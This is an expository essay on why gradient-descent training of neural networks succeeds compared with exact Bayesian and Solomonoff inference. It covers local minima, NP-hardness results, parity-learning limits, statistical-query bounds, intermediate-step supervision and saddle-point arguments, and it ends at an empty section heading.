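# Gradient descent versus exact Bayesian inference: local minima and why neural network training finds good solutions

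## Exact inference and local search: what each does

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the function's general form, and a computer sets the weights from examples, nearly always by gradient descent. At each step, the computer finds the small change to the weights that would reduce the error on the examples fastest, then makes that change. Gradient descent is a local search because each step uses only information about the error near the current weights.

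Bayesian inference starts by assigning a probability to every hypothesis under consideration, then updates all the probabilities together as data arrive. Solomonoff induction, its most general form, treats every computer program as a hypothesis. Mathematicians have proved that these exact methods predict well. Gradient descent on large networks has no such proof, but it works well anyway, and researchers still disagree about why.

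### One step of gradient descent

In supervised learning, the data are pairs of an input and its correct output, such as a photograph and the name of the object it shows. The training loss is a number that measures how badly the network fits these pairs. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used half the sum of the squared differences between the actual and desired outputs, so a loss of zero means a perfect fit.

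Take the smallest network in which anything interesting happens. It has one input x and two weights in a row, and its output is w₁w₂x. There is a single training pair: for input 1 the output should be 1. The training loss is then

L(w₁, w₂) = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)².

Suppose gradient descent starts at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, where the output is 0.5 and the loss is 0.125. The derivative of the loss with respect to w₁ is (w₁w₂ − 1)w₂ = −0.25, and with respect to w₂ it is (w₁w₂ − 1)w₁ = −0.5. Both are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss, and raising w₂ lowers it twice as fast. Gradient descent subtracts a small step size times the corresponding derivative from each weight. With a step size of 0.1, the new weights are 1.025 and 0.55, the output rises to about 0.564, and the loss falls to about 0.095. Further steps move the product w₁w₂ towards 1.

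The same rule applies to a network with millions of weights. Backpropagation, which Rumelhart and his co-authors described, computes all the derivatives in one forward pass and one backward pass. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reduces computation further by estimating the derivatives from a random batch of the data at each step.

The loss landscape is the training loss as a function of all the weights. A global minimum is a point where the loss is lowest. The example has infinitely many, since every pair of weights with product 1 gives a loss of zero, and all of these pairs compute the same function. At w₁ = w₂ = 0, both derivatives are zero, so gradient descent does not move. This point is a saddle point rather than a minimum, because raising both weights together lowers the loss, while raising one and lowering the other increases it. Gradient descent can escape it by starting even slightly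 off the line w₁ = −w₂.

A local minimum is a point from which no small change lowers the loss. It is called bad, or spurious, if the loss is much lower somewhere else. Adding a rectifier between the two weights in the example creates bad local minima. A rectifier, a common unit in modern networks, passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. At w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1, the rectifier outputs zero, the loss is ½, and a small change to either weight leaves the loss the same. Gradient descent that starts there stays there, even though the loss is zero at w₁ = w₂ = 1.

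### Bayes' rule over hypotheses, weights and functions

For a hypothesis h and data D, Bayes' rule is

P(h | D) = P(D | h) P(h) / P(D).

The prior, P(h), is the probability of hypothesis h before seeing the data D. P(D | h) is the probability of the data given h, and the posterior, P(h | D), is the probability of h given the data. Dividing by P(D) makes the posteriors add up to one.

Suppose bits arrive one at a time, and there are three hypotheses about where they come from. The first two bits are both 1.

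| Hypothesis | Prior | After the first 1 | After the second 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every bit is 1 | 1/2 | 4/7 | 8/9 |
| The bits alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 … | 1/4 | 2/7 | 0 |
| Each bit is a fair coin toss | 1/4 | 1/7 | 1/9 |

The second observation rules out the alternating hypothesis. The coin hypothesis remains, but with less weight, because it gave that observation a probability of only one half. To predict the third bit, the Bayesian averages over the remaining hypotheses instead of using only the most probable one, which gives 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × ½, or about a 94 per cent chance of another 1. Exact inference can't get stuck in a local minimum, because it doesn't have to reach any hypothesis from a neighbouring one.

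This averaging limits how much worse the mixture can do than any single hypothesis in it, and *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the bound in general form. The probability that the mixture gives to any sequence is a sum, and one term is hypothesis i's probability for the sequence times the hypothesis's prior w(i), so the mixture's probability is never lower than that term. If the loss on a prediction is −log₂ of the probability given to what happened, then on every sequence, however long, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most −log₂ w(i) bits. In the example, the mixture's total loss on an endless run of 1s is one bit, because "every bit is 1" had a prior of one half.

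For a neural network, the hypotheses can be settings of the weights. The prior is usually the distribution from which training would draw its starting weights. With the squared loss above and Gaussian output noise of unit variance, the posterior at a setting w is proportional to the prior there times e^(−L(w)). This shifts probability toward low-loss regions, but a region's total probability also depends on its size. With a hundred copies of the training pair, the dead region of the rectifier example would be weighted by only e^(−50), so it would hardly affect the predictions, whereas a local search that started there would never leave.

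Since many settings of the weights compute the same function, Bayes' rule can also be applied to functions. The prior P(f) is the total probability of all the weight settings that compute f. In the supplement to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues define the posterior as the probability that a network with randomly sampled weights expresses f, conditioned on the training data. If the data contain no noise, conditioning discards every function that gets a training example wrong and leaves the others in their prior proportions.

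### Solomonoff's prior and his bound

Exact Bayesian inference needs a list of hypotheses and a prior. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed including every hypothesis that a computer program could express, and Leonid Levin later made the proposal rigorous.

It rests on a measure of simplicity called Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x on a fixed universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because random tosses rarely contain a pattern that would make the program much shorter than the record itself.

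K(x) depends on the computer chosen. Any universal computer can run an interpreter for any other, so changing the machine alters K(x) by at most a constant, the length of the interpreter, whatever x is. This result, the invariance theorem, gives the measure some objectivity for long objects. If the interpreter takes a thousand bits, the correction is small for a complexity of a million bits, but it can be far larger than a twenty-bit object. Sterkenburg adds that the constant is harmless only if one fixes the machines first. If the object is given first, one can design a machine that prints it at a single keystroke, and the difference between two machines can then be arbitrarily large.

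Solomonoff's prior for a sequence x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x (leaving out those that merely add bits to a program that already does so), and |p| is the length of p in bits. Equivalently, M(x) is the probability that a universal computer fed with coin tosses will print x and then perhaps carry on. Each extra bit halves a program's contribution. The prediction that the next bit is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), which is the averaging of the three-hypothesis example extended to all programs at once.

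Now let a source μ, any probability rule that a program can simulate, generate the sequence. Write K(μ) for the length of the shortest such program. Solomonoff's bound is

expected total of (true probability − predicted probability)² ≤ c · K(μ),

where the total runs over all predictions, without end, and c is a constant. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work with the corresponding mixture over sources, in which each source has a weight proportional to 2^(−K(μ)). The argument about the mixture's total loss then limits its excess over the true source to K(μ) bits, and since squared error is at most ln 2 times this excess, c can be about 0.69.

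The predictor's total expected error over an infinite future is finite, and it is small if the source is simple. For a source with a 100-bit program, the total is at most 69, so the predictor will be off by more than 0.1 fewer than 7,000 times on average, however long the sequence runs. The bound holds even if nobody knows the source beforehand, but it covers only sources that a program can simulate, and it does not determine when the errors occur.

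Researchers dispute how much of this is due to the preference for short programs. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue for Solomonoff induction as a formal framework for inductive reasoning in general. Sterkenburg points out that the proof of reliability needs only a positive weight on every candidate source, and he doubts that simplicity adds anything to the explanation. He seems right about eventual convergence, but the size of the bound depends on the weights, so they determine which sources are easy to learn.

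### Why nobody can run the ideal

Computing M(x) requires knowing, for every program, whether it will ever print x. Some programs run forever without doing so, and no algorithm can identify all of them. Running more programs for longer gives a rising estimate of M(x), but never reveals how far that estimate is below the true value. The predictions are even harder to estimate, because each is a ratio of two such quantities and its estimate can move either way. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, worked out how uncomputable the different versions of the prior are.

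A cleverer design would not remove the difficulty, for a reason the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave in 1963. Sterkenburg's simplified version of the argument starts with any predictor that a computer can run and builds a sequence of bits that it fails to predict. At each step, we compute the probability the predictor gives to each possible next bit, then write down one with a probability of one half or less. A program can do this, so the sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns to predict it. Every predictor that runs on a real machine, including a trained network, therefore fails on some computable sequences. It must favour some sources over others, and that preference is its inductive bias.

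Solomonoff induction becomes computable if we limit the length of the programs and the time each may run. But there are 2^100, or about 10^30, strings of 100 bits, and a machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years. Each further bit doubles the time. Exact Bayesian inference over network weights also scales exponentially. A grid with just two values for each of a thousand weights has 2^1000 points.

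A bounded version also loses part of the guarantee. Li and Teng consider a predictor whose expected total log loss, averaged over sources according to the prior, is within η bits of the ideal. In the worst case, its squared error on a source μ is of the order of K(μ) + η · 2^K(μ), and they prove that no better bound of this kind is possible. For a source of 30 bits, a shortfall of a millionth of a bit makes the second term about a thousand. The error can be this large because some beginnings are improbable under the mixture but certain under one rare source, and a predictor can go badly wrong after such a beginning while barely raising its average loss. Averaged over sources by their prior weight, the extra error is only of the order of η.

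### Two questions inside one worry

People who train networks have worried about local minima since the method became popular. Rumelhart and his co-authors called them the most obvious drawback of their procedure. But they also reported that, over many tasks, networks very rarely got stuck at minima much worse than the best one. They had met the problem only in networks with just enough connections for the task. They attributed this to the extra dimensions that a few more connections add to the space of weights, which provide ways around the barriers. They based this on experience with small networks and offered no proof.

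Sontag and Sussmann (1989), in *Backpropagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima*, constructed training data for which the loss has a spurious local minimum even in a network without hidden units, the units between input and output. Small changes to the data do not remove it. The example proves that bad minima exist, but it doesn't show how often training reaches one.

In *Reflections After Refereeing Papers for NIPS*, the statistician Leo Breiman (1995) listed questions that he thought nobody had answered: why networks with so many parameters do not overfit (fit the quirks of their training data and fail on anything new), what their effective number of parameters is, why backpropagation does not head for a poor local minimum, and when one should stop it. He separated the question of whether training reaches a low training loss from whether the low-loss solution generalises (performs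 well on data not used in training), which discussions of local minima tend to merge. A perfect optimiser would find the lowest training loss, but its solution might still fail to generalise.

An exchange on the forum LessWrong about approximating Solomonoff induction shows how easily people confuse the two. The opening post presented neural networks as continuous versions of logic circuits, and hence as a practical approximation to a search over programs, but conceded that training returns a single model, whereas Solomonoff induction weighs every program. A critic answered that gradient descent finds only local optima and that finding the best network is computationally intractable. A defender replied that an overparameterised network, one with more weights than it needs to fit the data, in effect runs many descents in parallel, that the usual obstacles are saddle points, and that enough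 randomness will eventually reach the global optimum. The last claim is true but a weak defence, because blind guessing will also get there eventually. Nearly the whole argument was about how low the loss would go. However, one participant remarked that, on images, even the best possible setting of a plain network would do worse than a convolutional network, which applies the same small detector at every position in the picture. If that is right, how well a network generalises depends on more than how well it is optimised.

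*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2017) reports an experiment that separates fitting the training data from predicting new data. Zhang and colleagues took standard image networks and CIFAR10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a class drawn at random. SGD, with its settings unchanged, still fitted the training set perfectly, and the fitting was quick once it began. On new pictures the error was 90 per cent, the same as guessing among ten classes. The networks also fitted images whose pixels were scrambled or replaced with noise.

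The same networks, trained in the same way on the true labels, also reach a low error on new pictures. A low training loss therefore cannot be what makes a network generalise, since training achieves it in both cases. Zhang and colleagues also tried corrupting only a fraction of the labels, and the networks fitted these mixed sets perfectly too. If we treat the correctly labelled pictures as the whole training set, such a network has no training error but gives mostly wrong answers on the other pictures. So some weight settings fit good data and generalise badly, and SGD can find them when trained on corrupted labels. We need to explain why it does not end up at one of them when the labels are true.

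*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this conflicts with the textbook account of generalisation. On that account, a learner generalises because it can express only a limited class of functions, which keeps its error on new data close to its training error. Random labels force the error on new data to be high, so a limited learner should also have a high training error, but these networks have almost none. Explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, does not resolve the conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that networks can generalise without it, and that with it they mostly still fit random labels quite well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that bounds based only on the architecture are usually too weak, and that a useful explanation must also consider something else, such as the data, a prior over solutions or the bias of the training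 algorithm.

Mingard and colleagues also distinguish the first-order question of why networks generalise at all from the second-order question of how to improve a network that already generalises. Using smaller batches in SGD, for instance, can improve accuracy by up to five per cent. That matters a great deal in practice, but it is small compared with the gap between a working classifier and one that guesses.

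There are six competing views of why neural network training works. Sceptics argue that we should not expect local search to succeed, and they cite proofs that training a network is computationally hard in the worst case. Others reply that bad local minima become rare as networks grow, so descent reaches a low loss from almost any starting point. A third view is that solutions that generalise take up most of the volume of low-loss weights, so almost any method of finding a low loss would find one. Some researchers credit the optimiser, whose path through the loss landscape leads to some solutions and not others. The boldest proposal is that fitting a large network by local search amounts to what Lucius Bushnaq, in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, calls a "cheap bargain bin approximation" of Solomonoff induction. The last view is that deep learning needs no special theory, because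 its success already follows from an ordinary bound, under which a model that fits the data and compresses well must also predict well.

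## The case that local search carries no guarantee

Training can be computationally hard even for a network with three units. *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988) proved this for every training method, including gradient descent. A later line of argument concerns gradient descent in particular, which makes almost no progress on parity functions, even though exact Bayesian inference can identify them from a few dozen examples.

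### Training three units is NP-complete

Blum and Rivest's network has n binary inputs, all connected to two hidden units, which feed one output unit. Each unit switches on if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. The question is whether some choice of weights and thresholds classifies every training example correctly.

This problem is NP-complete. That means a proposed answer is quick to check, but a fast algorithm for finding one would also give fast algorithms for a large family of other problems, including the travelling salesman problem. "Fast" here means polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for this problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

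The proof turns another NP-complete problem, set splitting, into a training set. In set splitting, we have some items and a list of groups of items, and we ask whether we can divide the items into two parts so that no group lies wholly in one part. Take three items and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Blum and Rivest use one input bit per item. The all-zero input gets the label +, each input with a single 1 gets the label −, and each group becomes an input with 1s at its members and the label +. Putting items 1 and 3 in one part and item 2 in the other solves the puzzle, and it also gives weights that fit the data:

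| Input | Label | Hidden unit A: −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ | Hidden unit B: 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | + | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | − | −1 | 3 |
| 010 | − | 3 | −1 |
| 001 | − | −1 | 3 |
| 110 | + | 2 | 2 |
| 011 | + | 2 | 2 |

Each hidden unit switches on if its sum exceeds −½, and the output is + only if both are on. Unit A is off for items 1 and 3, and unit B is off for item 2. Both units are on for every group, because every group includes an item from each part, so each unit's sum includes a weight of 3 that outweighs the −1s.

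Conversely, any weights that fit the data give a valid split. Suppose instead that one hidden unit rejects every item in some group. Its threshold must be negative, since it accepts the all-zero input, and the sum for each item lies below that threshold. The sum for the whole group adds these negative numbers, so it is lower still, and the unit rejects the group too. But the group's label is +, which is a contradiction. A fast training algorithm would therefore solve set splitting. To finish the proof, Blum and Rivest add six examples on three extra inputs, which force the output unit to use the rule "both on".

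J. Stephen Judd had already proved a similar theorem for larger, less regular networks. His problem stays NP-complete even if the network only has to get two thirds of the examples right. Blum and Rivest's result is for threshold units, which gradient descent cannot train because their derivative is zero almost everywhere. DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag (1995) partly addressed this limitation in *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions* by proving hardness for a three-unit network with a particular continuous activation. They also observed that the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of inputs stays fixed.

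These theorems show that a network chosen in advance can be hard to train on some data. Blum and Rivest acknowledged that a different network, or a different encoding of the inputs, might make the same data easy, and they gave an example. Training is again NP-complete for a network whose output unit switches on when exactly one hidden unit is on and whose inputs may take three values. But a single threshold unit that also receives the product of every pair of inputs can fit any data that this network can fit, and linear programming can train that unit in polynomial time. This is consistent with the experience of Rumelhart and his co-authors that a few extra connections help.

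Extra size cannot help with every target, though. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that polynomial-size networks can express every function computable in polynomial time. If SGD always found the lowest training loss, it could learn all of these functions from a reasonable number of examples. That is impossible under mild cryptographic assumptions, because ciphers rely on functions that are quick to compute but that no efficient learner can predict from examples.

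### Why the gradient hardly depends on the target parity

A parity function reports whether an odd number of the bits in some subset S of the input are 1. The algebra is simpler if we write each bit as +1 or −1, with −1 standing for a 1. The parity is then a product:

χ_S(x) = ∏ xᵢ, over all i in S.

With n bits there are 2^n subsets, hence 2^n parities. Suppose someone picks S at random, draws inputs uniformly and labels them with χ_S.

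Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. In their product, each bit that belongs to both subsets is squared and drops out, leaving the product of the bits that belong to only one. Those bits are independent and fair ±1, so their product averages zero, and the two parities are called orthogonal. A guessed subset that is wrong by one bit therefore scores no better than a random guess.

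Now take a network f_w and the squared loss, averaged over all inputs:

L_S(w) = ½ E[(f_w(x) − χ_S(x))²].

Write g_j(x) for the derivative of the network's output with respect to weight j. The corresponding component of the gradient is

∂L_S/∂w_j = E[f_w(x) g_j(x)] − E[χ_S(x) g_j(x)].

Only the last term depends on the target. It is the correlation between χ_S and g_j. Since the 2^n parities are orthogonal, have a mean square of 1 and are as numerous as the possible inputs, they form a complete set of perpendicular axes for functions of n bits. Pythagoras's theorem then gives

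Σ_S E[χ_S(x) g_j(x)]² = E[g_j(x)²].

The right-hand side is a fixed amount, which the 2^n parities share between them. The average share is E[g_j²]/2^n. Adding up over all the weights, we get

variance of the gradient over targets ≤ G²/2^n, where G² = E‖∇f_w(x)‖².

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) prove this bound in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* for the squared loss and for a family of classification losses. It holds for any differentiable network with any weights, so a deeper or wider network doesn't help unless it makes G very large.

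For n = 30, 2^−30 is about 10^−9, so the part of the gradient that identifies the target has a typical size of about 3 × 10^−5 times G. A computer can store a number that small, but SGD has to estimate it from a batch of B examples, with a sampling error of roughly G/√B. That error falls to about 3 × 10^−5 times G only when B reaches about a billion, which is roughly the number of distinct inputs.

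Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also ran the experiment, training a network to compute the parity of a random subset of d bits. The network had one hidden layer of 10d rectifiers, although 3d/2 are enough to express any parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time. They attribute this to uninformative gradients rather than local minima or saddle points. The random choice of subset also matters, because a suitable recurrent network (one that reads its input a piece at a time) can learn the task if the target is always the parity of all the bits.

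### What exact inference does with the same data

A Bayesian who knows that the target is the parity of some subset of 30 bits starts with about a billion equally likely hypotheses. Each noiseless example rules out, on average, half of the wrong ones. After 40 examples, the expected number of wrong hypotheses left is 2^30/2^40, or about 0.001, so almost certainly only the true parity remains.

Nobody has to go through the billion hypotheses one at a time. Write the bits as 0 and 1 again, and let sᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to the subset and 0 if it doesn't. Each example is then a linear equation in the unknown sᵢ, with sums taken modulo 2. Suppose that for three bits the examples are 110 → 1, 011 → 1 and 111 → 0. The equations are

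s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives s₃ = 1 (modulo 2, −1 equals 1), so s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1, and the subset is {1, 3}. Solving such a system by Gaussian elimination takes about n³ steps, or 27,000 for 30 bits. The posterior gives equal weight to every solution of the equations, so exact Bayesian inference, which usually takes too much computation to be practical, takes little here.

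The figure of 40 examples depends on the learner knowing that the target is a parity. Solomonoff induction would need some more examples to make up for the length of a program that computes parities, but that length hardly grows with n. A Bayesian with a prior over network weights could need many more, depending on how rarely random weights compute a parity.

### Kearns's theorem

Michael Kearns proved a more general result about learners that never see individual examples. In his statistical-query model, the learner chooses a bounded function of an input and its label, and receives the average of that function over the data, to within some tolerance. He showed that no such learner can efficiently learn the class of all parities, where "efficiently" means with a number of queries that grows polynomially with n and a tolerance that shrinks no faster than one over a polynomial in n.

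The reason is the same as for the gradient. If a query's value is always 0 or 1, the calculation above shows that the variance of its average across parities is at most 2^−(n+2). With a tolerance of 0.01, Chebyshev's inequality implies that the true answer is within the tolerance of a single number for all but at most 2,500 of the 2^n parities. That number is an acceptable reply, and it lets the learner rule out at most 2,500 candidates. Ruling out half of the parities would take more than 200,000 queries for 30 bits, where there are about a billion parities, and more than 10^14 for 60 bits.

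Each component of the gradient of the average loss is the average of a function of an input and its label, so gradient descent on the average loss with slightly inaccurate gradients is a statistical-query algorithm. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) use this fact to apply Kearns's theorem to gradient descent in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, extend the hardness result to gradients of the loss on a finite sample. They also note that proofs of this type let an adversary choose the small errors in the gradient, so the theorems do not cover every way of rounding a number.

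### How small batches escape the theorem

Kearns's theorem does not apply to a gradient computed from a single example, because that gradient is not an average over the data. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) construct a network and starting weights for any learning problem that some algorithm solves in polynomial time from polynomially many examples. From those weights, SGD taking one example at a time matches the algorithm's accuracy. The starting weights don't depend on the target. In effect, the network contains a circuit that carries out the algorithm, and the weight updates serve as its memory. Gaussian elimination learns parities, so SGD on a suitable network learns them too.

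Full gradient descent has no such escape. Abbe and Sandon prove that, with batches of m examples and noise of size σ in the gradients,

error on new data ≥ ½ − (J/σ) · (1/m + C)^¼.

Here J, the junk flow, is the total gradient that training accumulates when the labels are random. C is the cross-predictability, the average squared correlation between two targets drawn from the class. It equals 2^−n for parities. When the network, the number of steps and 1/σ are all polynomial in n, a large enough m pushes the error towards one half. For m = 1, the bound does not rule out learning.

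Abbe, Kamath and colleagues later showed that what SGD can learn depends on the batch size b and the precision ρ, where each gradient component (between −1 and 1) is rounded to a multiple of ρ. If bρ is below 1/8, SGD can imitate any learner that works from examples. If b is well above log(n)/ρ², it can do no more than a statistical-query algorithm. With a precision of about a thousandth, SGD can imitate any such learner when batches have fewer than about 125 examples, and it is only certain to be limited to what statistical queries can do when batches are in the millions. Much ordinary training therefore lies outside the range in which anyone has proved that gradient descent must fail on parities.

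This result is not very reassuring, because the networks that escape are nothing like those that people train. An engineer would have to build a learning algorithm into the starting weights, and anyone who has that algorithm could run it directly. Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to prefer the SGD version. They take their theorem as a sign that impossibility results for deep learning need further assumptions. They also conjecture that SGD and full gradient descent, when started from ordinary random weights, both fail on any target that has too little correlation with a random network, even without added noise.

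### Sparse parities

Parities are easier to learn when few bits are relevant. If the learner knows that only 3 of 30 bits matter, there are 4,060 candidates rather than about a billion, and the target's average share of the gradient can be about 260,000 times larger. For k relevant bits out of n, statistical-query algorithms need on the order of n^k steps, which is a lot for large k but far below 2^n when k is small.

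Barak, Edelman and colleagues found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) that SGD comes close to this limit. They trained 15 network configurations on fresh random inputs of 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which 2, 3 or 4 were relevant, using batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination, SGD with at least one learning rate reached 100 per cent accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, and networks barely large enough to express the parity were less reliable and needed batches of 16 or more.

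In most runs the error stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues give good evidence that SGD was not searching at random during this time. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million trials did. The time to success also depended mostly on the starting weights and very little on which examples SGD happened to draw. They argue that the gradient is slightly different for the relevant bits from the start, and that each step amplifies this difference long before it shows up in the loss. They also prove that, in an idealised network, gradient descent with infinitely small steps spends nearly all of its time at an error of 49 per cent or more.

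Local search can solve a combinatorial problem without any built-in preference for small subsets. It still uses far more data than exact inference, which needs only about k log n examples, or a few more than 12 for 3 bits out of 30. The scaling also worsened on larger problems.

### Intermediate steps make parity learnable

A parity of 16 bits can be computed with a tree of 15 multiplications. Eight of them multiply pairs of input bits, four multiply pairs of the results, then two, then one. If the training data include the result of every multiplication, each step is a parity of only two earlier values. Thirty input bits have only 435 pairs, so training no longer requires a gradient that distinguishes one target from a billion others.

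Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compared two ways of training networks on an image task. Each example contained k small pictures of a line, and the label was the parity of the number of lines that sloped one way. Networks trained only on the final label succeeded for k = 1 and k = 2 but failed completely at k = 3, even after 20,000 steps. Networks also trained on the slope of each line did well for every k they tried, with only 2,500 steps. When Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measured the gradients at the start of training, they found that noise almost completely obscured the signal from k = 3 onwards. Earlier researchers had attributed a similar failure to local minima instead.

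Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved a theorem to this effect in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*. They consider a recurrent network that learns to compute the parity of an unknown half of the input bits, outputting the intermediate results before the answer. When the network receives the correct earlier results during training, a practice called teacher forcing, SGD learns the task in polynomially many updates. At test time the network must rely on its own earlier results, but the chance of a wrong answer is at most the sum of the chances of error at each step. With 15 steps and a 0.1 per cent chance of error at each, it is at most 1.5 per cent. The paper also extends the theorem to every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, given enough intermediate labels.

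Kim and Suzuki proved a stronger result for a one-layer transformer that writes out its intermediate results, as a language model does in chain-of-thought reasoning. With teacher forcing, a single gradient update is enough. Without it, the number of updates grows only logarithmically with k, if additional data let the model check its own steps. However, a fixed component makes learning much easier by turning the average of two ±1 values into their product, so training only has to find which two positions to combine.

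Later papers extend these results. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) gives guarantees for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its outputs, as well as for training on worked examples. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) covers the parity of all the input bits and derives a good learning bound with intermediate steps and a much worse one without them. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), training starts with the steps written out and gradually replaces them with blanks, until the model computes the parity in its internal state. This last result matters most to the dispute over local search, because the final network gives its answer without writing any steps. Gradient descent reaches that network through this sequence of training data, although it could not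 find such a network from the answers alone.

Intermediate labels give the learner substantial help, since whoever writes them must already know which bits matter. Exact Bayesian inference doesn't need them. But many real sources of data contain intermediate steps, such as worked solutions in textbooks, and some targets, known as staircase functions, have easier parts that help in the same way.

### Noise removes the shortcut

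Gaussian elimination works only because every equation is correct. It adds equations together, so if one label in ten is wrong, a sum of 15 equations has only about a 52 per cent chance of being correct. For 100 bits, sums of 50 equations are common, and these are correct barely more than half the time.

Exact inference still needs little data. Each example now carries about 0.53 bits of information rather than one, so about 190 examples, plus a margin, identify a parity of 100 bits. But the obvious way to compute the posterior is to score all 2^100 parities against the data, and nobody knows a fast alternative. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (2000) presents an algorithm that is only slightly faster than exponential. It runs in polynomial time if the parity depends on only the first O(log n · log log n) bits, and this case gave the first efficient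 noise-tolerant algorithm for a class that statistical queries cannot learn.

Barak and colleagues report that researchers believe every algorithm needs on the order of n^k steps to learn sparse parities with noise, and that several cryptographic schemes depend on this. If they are right, SGD is close to the best any efficient method can do on such data. Exact inference still needs fewer examples, but it needed less computation on noiseless parities because of an algebraic trick that fails when a few labels are wrong.

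### What hardness theorems imply for practical tasks

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Blum and Rivest showed that some training sets are hard for their network, but not how often such sets occur. The parity results are stronger because they apply to nearly every subset, but they assume uniformly random inputs. If the bits are biased, so that each is 1 more often than 0, parities of similar subsets are correlated, and a nearly correct guess at the subset predicts the labels better than one that is far off. Several groups have proved that networks can learn parities efficiently under various favourable input distributions.

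Parity is also relevant to both of Breiman's questions, whether training reaches a low loss and whether the solution generalises. When every batch is new, the loss on a large random parity stays high. On a fixed set of 40 examples, a large network could reach zero loss by memorising the labels, as Zhang and colleagues' networks did with random labels. It could still do no better than chance on new inputs, even though the 40 examples are enough to determine the parity function.

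Furman and colleagues call the worst-case results clearly unrealistic as a description of practice, given how well deep learning works. They argue that the results still constrain any theory of why it works, because an explanation that would apply equally to every target must be wrong. This seems right, and the constraint applies even to theories that describe the loss landscape correctly. Furman and colleagues analyse a class of models that can express parities and have no bad local minima of a certain kind, yet gradient descent cannot learn those parities efficiently, perhaps because of saddle points.

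An explanation must therefore include some property of photographs or text that random parities lack. One candidate is that partial knowledge improves predictions. A classifier that detects only pointed ears already recognises cats better than chance, and gradient descent can build on that. But knowing 14 of the 15 bits in a parity still gives predictions no better than chance.

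## The case that large networks have few bad minima

Hardness proofs do not establish how often descent gets stuck on an ordinary problem. Many researchers have argued that in a large network it almost never does, because descent gets stuck at a point only if no direction from there lowers the loss, and a large network has millions of directions.

### Counting directions

At a critical point the gradient is zero, so whether descent can continue depends on how the loss curves there. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, gives one curvature for each of N perpendicular directions, where N is the number of weights. If any curvature is negative, the loss falls in that direction and the point is a saddle, so a local minimum must have no negative curvatures.

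If a fair coin decided the sign of each curvature at a critical point, a network with N weights would have a minimum there with probability 2^−N, which is about 10^−301 for a thousand weights. Dauphin, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, gave a more careful argument from the statistical physics of random functions. In those functions, critical points with a high loss nearly always have many downward directions, and minima have a loss close to the lowest value. Dauphin and colleagues also searched for critical points in small networks and found the same pattern, in which the share of negative curvatures rose with the training error.

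Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015) reached a similar conclusion in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, using a spin glass, a physical model of disordered magnets. In that model, most local minima lie in a narrow band just above the lowest loss, and minima above the band become exponentially rare as the network grows. But to model a network as a spin glass, they had to assume that the inputs arriving along different paths are independent and that whether a path is active doesn't depend on the input, neither of which is true of a real network.

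Descent can fail even if minima are a tiny fraction of critical points. For example, a loss could be a sum of N separate terms, one per weight, each with a deep valley, a shallower valley and a hump between them. Each weight then has three critical values, so there are 3^N critical points, and 2^N of them are minima. With 100 weights, fewer than one critical point in 10^17 is a minimum. Descent still ends at a minimum from almost every start, and if the valleys are equally wide, it finds the best one with probability 2^−100. Most runs would end with about half the weights in the wrong valley, and so at nearly the same loss. Similar final losses therefore don't prove that those losses are near the lowest possible.

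Auer, Herbster and Warmuth (1996) proved in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* that the number of local minima in a single neuron's loss can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The coin-flip count is therefore only a heuristic. It assumes that the curvatures are independent and that descent picks a critical point at random.

### Deep linear networks

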